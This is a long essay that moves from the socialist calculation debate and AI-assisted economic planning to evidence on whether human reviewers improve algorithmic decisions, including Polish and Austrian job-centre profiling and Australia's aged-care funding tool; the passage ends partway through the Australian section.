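The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the dispute in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, which considered a state that owned all the land, factories and machines. People could still buy bread with money, but nobody would buy or sell a lathe or a steelworks, so these would have no market price. Engineers planning a railway might have to choose between a route through a hill, which needs more steel, and one around it, which needs more labour. In a market, they could compare the two costs in money. Mises's planner would know only the tonnes of steel and hours of labour, and could not tell which route would use up more of what other people need.

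Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for steel and managers order what they need at that price. The board raises the price if they order more than the steelworks can supply and lowers it if steel piles up. Lange's proposal, the best-known defence of planning, left people free to choose their own occupations.

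Ana, Ben and Cara could be allocated this way if each kept what they produced and paid the board a fee for the job: 9 units for nursing, 5 for driving and 7 for clerical work. These fees add up to 21, the ceiling used to prove that the planner's arrangement was the best. If the workers care only about what they have left, Ana becomes a nurse, because she breaks even in that job but would lose one unit as a driver and two as a clerk. Ben breaks even only as a clerk and Cara only as a driver, so the fees lead to the planner's arrangement without anyone giving an order.

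Now suppose that being a clerk is worth 4 extra units to Ana. At the old fees, she and Ben both want the clerk's job and nobody wants to be a nurse. If the board cuts the nursing fee to 8 and raises the clerical fee to 7.5, Ana chooses the clerk's job and Ben chooses nursing, so the board has taken Ana's wishes into account without asking her what they are.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. He objected that no single mind ever has it, because it is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little about particular places and moments. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

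In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange argued that computers had resolved this objection. *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes his proposal to put the equations on a computer and get the solution in less than a second. Lange regarded the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, but he conceded that some problems might be too large for any computer.

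### Computing the plan

Planners who wanted to use a computer already had a suitable method. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed linear programming, which finds the quantities that maximise a weighted sum while staying within limits such as the available steel and labour. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take to plan a whole economy with it. The best guarantee he knew of put the number of arithmetic steps in proportion to:

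(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of limits, and ε is how far the result may be from the best plan. If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of quantities, the number of steps grows as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, the plan has to set 12 billion quantities, and computing it would take about a thousand years even at Shalizi's speed.

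Getting the time back to one second would take about 35 doublings of computing speed. Getting it down to a year would take only ten, so this part of the estimate may not hold for long. But under the same formula, each doubling lets the planner handle only about 22 per cent more quantities in the same time. Accepting a rougher plan saves little, because the number of steps depends on the tolerance, ε, only through its logarithm. Loosening the tolerance from one part in a million to one part in a thousand only halves the work.

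A better algorithm could help more than a faster machine. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, defended planning by computer in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They argue that most goods are not used to make most other goods, so a planner can leave out most of the possible connections. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* gives the example that nobody uses yogurt to make steel.

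Suppose a tonne of steel requires half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal requires a tenth of a tonne of steel, and consumers want 100 tonnes of each. The planner starts with targets of 100 tonnes each. Producing that much would use 10 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, so the planner raises the targets to 110 and 150. Meeting the new targets would take more inputs, so the planner raises them again, to 115 and 155. After four rounds the targets are 115.75 and 157.75, close to the exact solution of about 115.8 and 157.9.

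Each round takes one multiplication for each ingredient of each product. If 12 billion products have 100 ingredients each and the planner needs 20 rounds, it must do 24 trillion multiplications. A machine that does a trillion a second would finish in 24 seconds, not counting the time to move the data.

This is much faster partly because the problem is easier. The planner starts with a fixed list of what consumers should get and one recipe for each product, and works out how much of everything to make. The calculation cannot settle whether the railway should go through the hill or around it, which was Mises's question. Shalizi's version allows a choice among recipes if costs rise in proportion to output. When they do not, as with a flight that costs nearly the same full or empty, he knew of no general method that works on a large scale. Fixed costs are also a problem in markets, where they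 tend to produce monopolies.

In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi describes the difficulties as matters of scale rather than principle. He thinks planning works where the problem is small enough, the data are good and the objective is clear, and that these limits will widen as computers improve. Lange's estimate of a second was therefore too optimistic, but the difficulty of the computation is by itself a weak reason to reject a computer planner permanently.

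### Collecting the data

A planner assigning 30 million workers to 30 million jobs would need a table like Ana's with 900 trillion entries. Nearly all of them would be guesses about people doing work they have never done.

Hayek thought that official statistics would leave out much of what matters, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. His examples include a shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty and a manager who knows that somebody's skill is going to waste. Even the data planners did collect were poor. *Optimizing things in the USSR* mentions a researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent on modelling.

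In the early 1970s, Chile's government under President Salvador Allende tried to collect economic data quickly through Cybersyn, a telex network that linked state-run factories to a computer in Santiago. The British management theorist Stafford Beer helped design it. Factories sent in figures such as output and absences, and a program looked for unusual changes. Factory managers had some time to fix a problem before the system alerted their superiors. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, officials used the telex machines to find working trucks and direct supplies, which helped them respond to shortages. The system was still unfinished when the military overthrew Allende in September 1973, and it never computed a plan for the economy or assigned people to jobs.

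In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could weaken Hayek's objection. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. The managers can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her café has more reason to do this, because she can still profit from what she has learned if she falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them.

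The model compares these advantages using two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of that effort's value, as it would be with headquarters involved, that she could get on her own. Central ownership is certain to produce more when:

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the value on her own, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

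The conclusion reverses if her knowledge cannot be transferred. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning a café it cannot run without her, and taking it away gives her less reason to learn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as the case Hayek described. They expect AI to make more local knowledge transferable, for example by learning from sales records and transcripts of skilled people at work. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now analyse detailed sales data from its shops.

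Headquarters must also be able to process the information it collects. Suppose the chain has 100 cafés and α is still a fifth. If headquarters can handle the information from ten cafés, coordination would have to make a manager's effort about 12 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can handle all 100, about 1.2 times is enough.

Their evidence comes mostly from American business. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to instruct shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This fits the theory, but much of it happened before modern AI, and none of these firms planned an economy. Walmart buys from suppliers at market prices, and its workers can leave for other employers. Shalizi points out that planning inside a firm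 is easier because the firm has a simple objective, profit, which it can calculate from prices.

Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that people at headquarters already have much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market a product or manage supplies. AI might give that knowledge to café owners, who would then need headquarters less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility, but think that where local decisions depend heavily on one another, the gains from coordination would still favour the centre. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about socialism. He seems right, since the model does not include competing firms or a government that people cannot quit.

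### Work that nobody has tried

The strongest objection to a planner with good data is that some of the facts it needs do not exist yet. Boettke and Candela made this argument in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), before Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter appeared. They were responding to others who hoped AI would make socialism workable. They hold that markets discover things through competition, and that better computation cannot replace this process. In *Markets and Machines* (2026), Boettke and Giguère add that prices come out of real exchanges, so a planner who abolished those exchanges would have no such prices to collect.

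Defenders of planning dispute how much this proves. In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood argue that advances in computing affect whether planning is feasible, even if one accepts the Austrian account of markets. Lange's board kept real shops and real job applicants, so it could learn from what people chose. The objection is more serious for a planner that replaces people's choices altogether.

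Jobs are a good example. Hayek noted how much people have to learn in any job after their formal training, and they also learn whether they like it. A student may think she wants to be a nurse and find after a month of night shifts that she does not. No survey taken beforehand could have recorded that she would dislike the work.

Suppose Cara's predicted output of 6 as a nurse is an average. There is a one in five chance that she has a gift for the work and would produce 14, and otherwise she would produce 4. A planner who maximises this year's expected output makes her a driver, for the usual total of 21, and never learns whether she has the gift. If Cara tries nursing for a year, the best arrangement is for Ben to be a clerk and Ana a driver, and the expected total is 6 + 7 + 4 = 17, four units lower.

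If Cara turns out to be gifted, she can stay, and the total in each later year is 14 + 7 + 4 = 25, four units more than before. The chance of this is one in five, so the expected gain is 0.8 units a year, which makes up for the loss from the trial after five further years. A planner looking ahead over a whole career should therefore let Cara try.

So a planner can create some of the missing knowledge by running trials, and the objection applies mostly to a planner that assigns people permanently. Labour markets do not always produce this knowledge either. Someone with rent to pay may be unable to afford a year of training, and an employer may not risk hiring her. But in a market Cara would decide for herself whether to try nursing, whereas the planner could make Ana, who wanted to be a clerk, spend the year driving a van so that it could test somebody else's talent.

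The planner could still use only what it could measure. Patients treated and hours worked may show whether Cara is good at nursing, but she knows best whether she can bear to do it for thirty years. Karadimas (2023) argues that much local knowledge is accessible only to the people in the situation, and that advanced AI does not overcome this. In a labour market, people reveal some of this knowledge by resigning. A planner that forbade resignations, as the Soviet Union did for many workers from 1940, would lose that information and take away the workers' remedy.

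The loss could also affect the planner's software. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint, argues that large AI models learn economic patterns from data that markets have coordinated. A model trained on the careers people chose might predict well for a few years after the planner took over, but as occupations and tastes changed, it would have fewer free choices to learn from.

### Getting truthful reports

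A factory manager who can make 1,000 coats has a reason to report that he can make 800, since he will then get an easy target. Shalizi thinks there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners about resources and capacity. Rewarding output also gives managers a reason to neglect quality. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's book about Soviet planning, observes that a manager judged by the number of products does better with ten million defective ones than with slightly fewer excellent ones.

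The Soviet economy also had weak computers, poor data and a disputed objective, so its failure cannot show which problem was decisive.

Shalizi is too pessimistic, at least about people's wishes. If the board asked Ana what the clerk's job was worth to her, she could exaggerate and say 40 units. Economists have a method that removes the temptation to exaggerate: charge each worker for the output that everyone else loses because of her assignment. If Ana took no job, Ben and Cara could produce 14 units together. They produce 12 if Ana is a nurse and 13 if she is a clerk, so the board charges her 2 units for nursing and 1 for clerical work.

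After the charge, Ana keeps 7 units as a nurse. As a clerk she keeps 4 plus whatever the job itself is worth to her, so she gains by asking for it only if it is worth more than 3. Moving her raises the combined total, including her satisfaction, under the same condition. If she exaggerates, she may get a job that leaves her worse off. Deferred acceptance achieves something similar without money, because the side that applies cannot gain by misstating its preferences.

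The charging scheme is harsh on people who have little to pay with, and workers can cheat it by acting together. Neither method checks the predictions of output, so if Ana knows that a good score in nursing will keep her out of the office, she can deliberately do badly on the nursing test.

A planner might watch people work instead of asking them questions. *Labor as Capital* describes how firms can record skilled workers in detail and turn their expertise into an AI model that the firm owns. Skill used to stay with the worker, and the firm had to keep paying her to use it. Once workers understand what the recordings are for, some will hide their best methods or stop developing new ones, just as a café manager has less reason to learn about her neighbourhood once headquarters owns the results. Better surveillance could therefore make the data less accurate.

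### Choosing the objective

Even a planner with perfect information needs to know how many towels are worth one more coat. Kantorovich avoided the question by having planners fix the proportions of goods in advance and then produce as much as possible in those proportions, but as Shalizi notes, somebody still has to choose the proportions.

Voters could choose the plan, but nobody can compare plans with billions of entries, so they would have to vote on summaries. Officials would then fill in the details, and deciding whether a small town gets a bus or a clinic is also a value judgment. A dictator would have the same difficulty, because one person cannot have a considered preference about every product in every place.

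Cockshott and Cottrell would let shoppers' purchases guide which consumer goods are made. Planners would sell the goods at prices that match demand to supply, then make more of whatever sells for more than the labour it took to produce. This works for goods such as coats, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on hospitals or how far a worker's wishes should count against her output.

Markets also have an objective, in effect, because they give more weight to people with more money. Ana got the clerk's job under the board's fees because she could give up some of her output for it. Someone with a sick child and no savings might want the job just as much but be unable to pay. Shalizi concludes that markets reflect people's needs well only when everyone has roughly similar amounts to spend.

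Two experiments published in 2022 used AI to design rules for taxing or sharing income. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng and colleagues created a simulated economy whose workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, and each learns by trial and error how to balance income against effort. A separate program learns what tax rate to set for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The researchers told this program to maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

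In a 2020 version of the work, the program scored 16 per cent higher on that measure than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It still outperformed the formula when some simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. When the researchers tried a learned tax schedule on human players in a simplified game, it performed about as well as Saez's formula. The program set incentives to meet an objective that people had given it, and the simulated workers chose their own trades.

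In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues tried to learn the objective as well. In their game, four players start with unequal sums and decide how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among them. Players try two rules and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers trained programs to imitate how people played and voted, then had an AI system search for the rule that would win the most votes.

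With new human players, the AI system's rule beat several standard ones, including equal shares and shares proportional to each player's contribution. It rewarded people for contributing a large part of what they had, so a poor player who gave most of her money did well and a rich player who gave little got almost nothing back. Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained to win majorities could neglect minorities, and do not propose letting AI govern.

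The players could vote sensibly because the game took minutes and they had tried both rules, whereas nobody can live through two careers before voting on how to assign them. The rule in the game also affected only the players who voted on it. If Ana, Ben and Cara voted on their own jobs, Ana and Ben would choose the arrangement that gives everyone their first choice, and Cara would be equally happy either way. Their patients and customers would lose three units of output, and might well vote for the planner's arrangement if they had a say.

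## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

An allocation system will sometimes misapply its objective or work from bad data, no matter who chose the objective. Many governments rely on human reviewers to catch these errors. Like appeals, review helps only if it corrects more results than it makes worse.

### The condition for review to help

Suppose the machine gets a share e of cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share c of those errors and spoil a share w of the correct results. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if:

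e × c > (1 − e) × w

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. If a machine errs in 5 per cent of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 30 per cent of these correct 15. If they also wrongly change 2 per cent of the 950 correct results, they add 19 mistakes. That leaves 54 wrong decisions and raises the error rate to 5.4 per cent.

| Machine's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases | Corrected | Spoiled | Error rate after review |
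|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 6 | about 20 | 3.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 5.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 15.6% |

These reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce when the machine errs in 6.25 per cent of cases. As the software improves, reviewers have to become more accurate to be worth having, but their accuracy may well fall because fewer errors give them less practice at spotting them.

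When a case has only two possible results, such as paying or refusing a benefit, the condition requires more than half of the reviewers' overrides to be right. In the example, they overrode 34 results, and 15 of those overrides were right. We can therefore learn little from the number of overrides alone. Green notes that European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. An agency could satisfy that guidance even if most of its reviewers' overrides were wrong.

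Review can do more good if it covers fewer cases. Suppose the agency can pick out 100 of the 1,000 cases, perhaps those with contradictory records, and the machine errs in 20 of them. If the same reviewers checked only those cases, they would correct 6 of the errors and spoil one or two correct results. The overall error rate would fall from 5 to about 4.6 per cent, and the reviewers would have ten times as long for each case.

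### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors in an experiment with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to point out, compared with 3 per cent for students with only the gauges.

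Police officers have accepted wrong matches from facial recognition software. Green reports that officers in London judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, and that police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

American judges, by contrast, regularly overrule algorithms that assess whether defendants should be released before trial. In several places they have often detained people the algorithm recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green considers these overrides harmful. The harm is hard to prove for any one detention, since the judge may have known something the score left out and nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. The racial difference is harder to explain innocently.

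The usual remedies for automation bias are weak. According to Green, the bias persists even after people have been trained and told to verify the machine's results. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated apartment prices with a model's help, and those who could see how the model worked were less able to correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

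Many of the experiments behind Green's low opinion of human oversight gave laypeople an unfamiliar task on a screen. An experienced caseworker who meets the claimant might do better, and two European employment services tested this.

### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About 30 per cent were in the third, and job centres offered them very little. The software scored 24 answers. Eight came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview. The counsellor could then accept the profile or change it.

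Counsellors rarely changed the profiles. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors altered 0.58 per cent of profiles, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had altered at least one. Both figures can be true because there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014. If each person was profiled once, the average counsellor made about 1.4 changes. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) draw on later research and put the share of altered profiles below 4 per cent, so the 0.58 per cent figure may describe only the early period.

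If the software was wrong in 5 per cent of cases and every early change corrected an error, the counsellors still caught fewer than one error in eight. They also could not have introduced many mistakes of their own, at least through the official override.

Misplaced trust doesn't explain well why staff are reluctant to overrule an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it.

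Earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four other kinds of factor that shape oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish records contain examples of each.

The policy was ambiguous because the ministry wanted decisions to be uniform but also gave counsellors the final say. Its handbook allowed them to change a profile if a person's attitude did not match his answers. This helped them catch claimants they suspected of cheating, which is a different task from catching the software's mistakes.

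The organisation gave counsellors little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. One understaffed office profiled 60 to 70 people a day at roughly seven minutes each. Twenty-minute interviews would have required nearly three times as many staff. AlgorithmWatch adds that counsellors feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change they had made.

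Counsellors also differed in how they handled the questions. Some only read them aloud, while others explained them in plainer words. Some skipped questions because they thought they already knew the answers. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they could not correct a wrong guess.

The software made it easier for counsellors to accept a profile than to change it. Only counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the software recorded all changes.

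Some counsellors influenced the result through the answers they entered. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might have difficulty finding work, but homelessness was not one of them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. That profile gave access to almost nothing, so human discretion can hurt the person it is meant to protect. The official count of overrides includes none of these decisions.

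Even a complete record of the counsellors' decisions could not show how many errors they caught, because nobody had established what a correct profile was. The law required help to suit each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found from internal documents that the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. The ministry had not statistically analysed people's needs or their chances of finding work.

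The ministry later quietly changed its targets to 15, 70 and 15 per cent. It expected this to affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people, more than 10 per cent of the unemployed. Counsellors changed about one profile in 170, according to the early figure. The ministry therefore made the most consequential human decisions about the system, and no reviewer could correct them.

Unemployed people had no formal way to appeal against their profile. Poland stopped using the software in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the software could use.

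### Austria's jobseeker model

Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed a similar system called AMAS. It estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work from characteristics such as age, gender, education and health, and from the regional labour market. People with low estimated chances could use most forms of support but not expensive specialised training.

On paper, Austrian advisers had better conditions for review than Polish counsellors. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the Austrian advisers had to interview each jobseeker before assessing her chances. The AMS trained them to consider her motivation, housing, debts and detailed qualifications, which the model left out. They could ask a designated colleague to check a doubtful result, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Managers could monitor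 how often advisers changed the model's results and intervene if an adviser routinely accepted them.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, when the AMS had planned to introduce it nationwide. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. The authority, which had argued that advisers might in some cases rely on the profile alone, took the case to the higher administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The higher court sent the case back in light of the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

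The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court found no indication that the advisers would do so, given their instructions and the monitoring. That finding may be a good answer to the Article 22 question of whether the advisers really made the decisions, but it is poor evidence that they would have caught mistakes. Polish counsellors could also change results, and training and instructions have not eliminated automation bias elsewhere.

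The pilot that began in late 2018 could have provided better evidence if someone had compared the advisers' corrections with whether people later found work. But the AMS had to delete all the data in autumn 2020 to comply with the ban. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the deletion destroyed almost all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros and that the head of the AMS has ruled out a revival. Eurofound's view that the judgment supports the system's continued use therefore matters only for future systems.

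### Overruling a good test and a faulty score

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed about 15 per cent longer.

Some managers often overruled the test by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. If they were mostly acting on something useful they had learned in the interview, their hires should have done at least as well as other managers'. But among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Managers were not randomly assigned to overrule the test, so other differences between them may account for some of this. Length of stay is also only one measure of a good worker. Still,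 the pattern is strong evidence that many of the exceptions were mistakes.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call screeners at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to open an investigation. Software shows them a risk score based on government records. For a time, a technical fault caused it to display wrong scores in some cases, and the researchers later worked out what it should have displayed. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

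The screeners had heard the caller's allegations, which the software did not use. A very high score must have looked odd to them when the complaint was minor and the family had little history. But the hiring managers also had independent information from their interviews, and it does not seem to have helped them.

The formula may explain the difference. The hiring test was working as designed, so an exception was likely to replace a better choice with a worse one. In Pennsylvania, the fault had created errors for screeners to catch. The study also counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated. It therefore shows that screeners can notice a malfunction, which is easier than improving on a model that works properly. Reviewers may be worth having just to catch malfunctions, if they can leave ordinary results alone.

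### Experiments with biased advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. People may therefore defer too much to advice in general, in which case replacing the software with a human adviser would not solve the problem.

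Their second experiment, with 904 people, found that participants were more likely to follow advice when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. This can make review unfair even if it reduces errors overall. Suppose a machine wrongly refuses 50 people from each of two groups, and reviewers correct 20 of the errors in one group and 10 in the other. The reviewers have corrected 30 per cent of the errors but created a gap between the groups.

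The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, reviewers can learn to resist biased advice, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

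In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the AI's advice.

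Even a careful reviewer can miss bias when judging one case at a time. If a system prefers a man to a slightly better qualified woman, the recommendation may look like a reasonable judgment about two similar applicants. The pattern appears only over many decisions, so someone has to compare the results by gender, which an auditor could do in an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that simulated the racially biased hiring advice language models can give. The 528 participants chose among applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs matched for quality. With no advice, or with neutral advice, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. The advice influenced even some participants who thought it was poor or unimportant.

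The applicants were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by using the advice to break a tie. They might have resisted a recommendation to hire someone plainly worse. But many real shortlists contain applicants who are hard to tell apart, and a system that breaks every tie the same way can exclude a whole group without making a single recommendation that looks wrong. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13 per cent more likely to choose people who defied racial stereotypes, a much smaller effect than that of the biased advice.

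### What reviewers need

Reviewers need information that the machine did not have, such as a nurse's notes on falls she treated at home. They may use that information better if they record a provisional decision before seeing the score. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score, so it may be too late to ask reviewers to consider all the evidence once they have seen the score. But deciding first means the reviewer has to decide the whole case, so the agency saves much less by automating.

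Reviewers need time to catch mistakes, but time alone is probably not enough. A Polish counsellor with 20 seconds per question could hardly investigate anything. As far as the study shows, the hiring managers were under no such pressure, yet their exceptions still tended to produce worse hires. Extra time helps most when reviewers can use it to investigate, for example by phoning the claimant or asking for a missing document.

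Authority to override the software does little good if officials expect trouble for using it. In Poland, officials could avoid paperwork only by agreeing with the software. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking officials for a short reason on a random sample of all decisions, including those where they agreed with the software.

Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Lenders and hiring managers never learn how the people they rejected would have done, and benefits officials may not hear of a wrongful refusal unless the claimant complains. Airport security partly solves this problem with software that sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then shows the screener whether they spotted it. An agency could do the same with invented claims containing known errors, as long as it removed them before they affected anyone's payments. Without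 such tests, seeing a correct result 95 times out of 100 steadily encourages reviewers to stop checking.

The last condition is that the software lets officials record what they find. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that American disability examiners must use. It takes them through a fixed series of screens and produces the official explanation of the decision. If the program has no place for a legally valid line of reasoning, that reasoning does not appear in the explanation, and a court reviewing the case has no reason to ask about it.

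An agency can also remove an option from the software. American immigration officers used a risk assessment that could recommend detaining or releasing a person. Their agency then removed the recommendation to release. Talbert cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases, although the agency had made no formal rule. Australia removed the human override from its care funding system.

These conditions cost money, and there is little evidence for some of them. Nobody has shown, for example, that giving benefits officials regular feedback makes their overrides more accurate than the software. Green would require tests of human review and would also have agencies improve or abandon software that needs frequent correction. That seems right as a general policy, but reviewers could still look for malfunctions and missing facts, since even good software can receive a corrupted file.

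### A trial that could settle the matter

The EDPS calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. To learn whether review reduces errors, an agency needs to investigate only the cases where reviewers overrode the software, because a reviewer who agrees with the software does not change the outcome.

The software would store its result before a reviewer saw the case. Skilled assessors would later investigate every overridden case from the beginning, without knowing what the software or the reviewer had decided. The agency would mix in other cases so that the assessors could not guess which ones the reviewer had changed. In the opening example, reviewers raised the error rate from 5 to 5.4 per cent. A trial would need about 17,000 reviewed cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase that small, but only about 570 of those would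 be overrides.

To find out what makes review work, the agency would have to assign cases at random to different procedures. In one group, the software's result would take effect without routine review. In another, officials would see the result and have five minutes to accept or change it. In a third, officials would have twenty minutes, the full file and a phone call with the claimant, and would record their own decision before seeing the software's. If the two differed, a colleague would decide. The assessors would then check a random sample from every group, including cases nobody had changed, to estimate how many errors remained under each procedure.

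Claimants in all the groups would keep their right to appeal, and anyone the assessors found had been wrongly refused would receive what they were owed. The agency should publish the results separately for women, ethnic minorities and disabled people, because an average could hide the fact that reviewers correct errors only for some groups. It should run the trial for at least a year, because officials who know someone is checking their work may be unusually careful for the first few weeks.

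The trial requires software that records the original facts. In Poland, counsellors could steer the result through the answers they entered, so the stored result would already have included their judgment. The trial also requires a right answer that assessors can find, such as how many hours of home care someone needs. Two assessors should examine each case, because even skilled people disagree. Assessors could not have determined who belonged in Poland's third profile, because the ministry had decided in advance roughly how many people to put there.

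If the officials given twenty minutes still got most of their overrides wrong, the agency would do better to stop routine review and spend the money on better software and hearing appeals. If they got most of them right and the officials given five minutes did not, the agency would have good grounds to pay for the extra fifteen minutes.

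## Australia's removal of the human override in care funding

Australia ended human overrides in one of its largest care programmes without running a trial of that kind. Since 1 November 2025, software has set how much government-funded help an older person gets at home, and assessors are not allowed to change the amount.

### From an interview to a funding level

The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as cleaning, meals and gardening to help older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters her answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then assigns her one of eight funding levels or classes her as ineligible, and another sets her priority in the queue. Level 1 is worth 10,731 Australian dollars a year and level 8 is worth 78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire.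 At last, someone’s listening*. Someone placed one level too low loses between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year.

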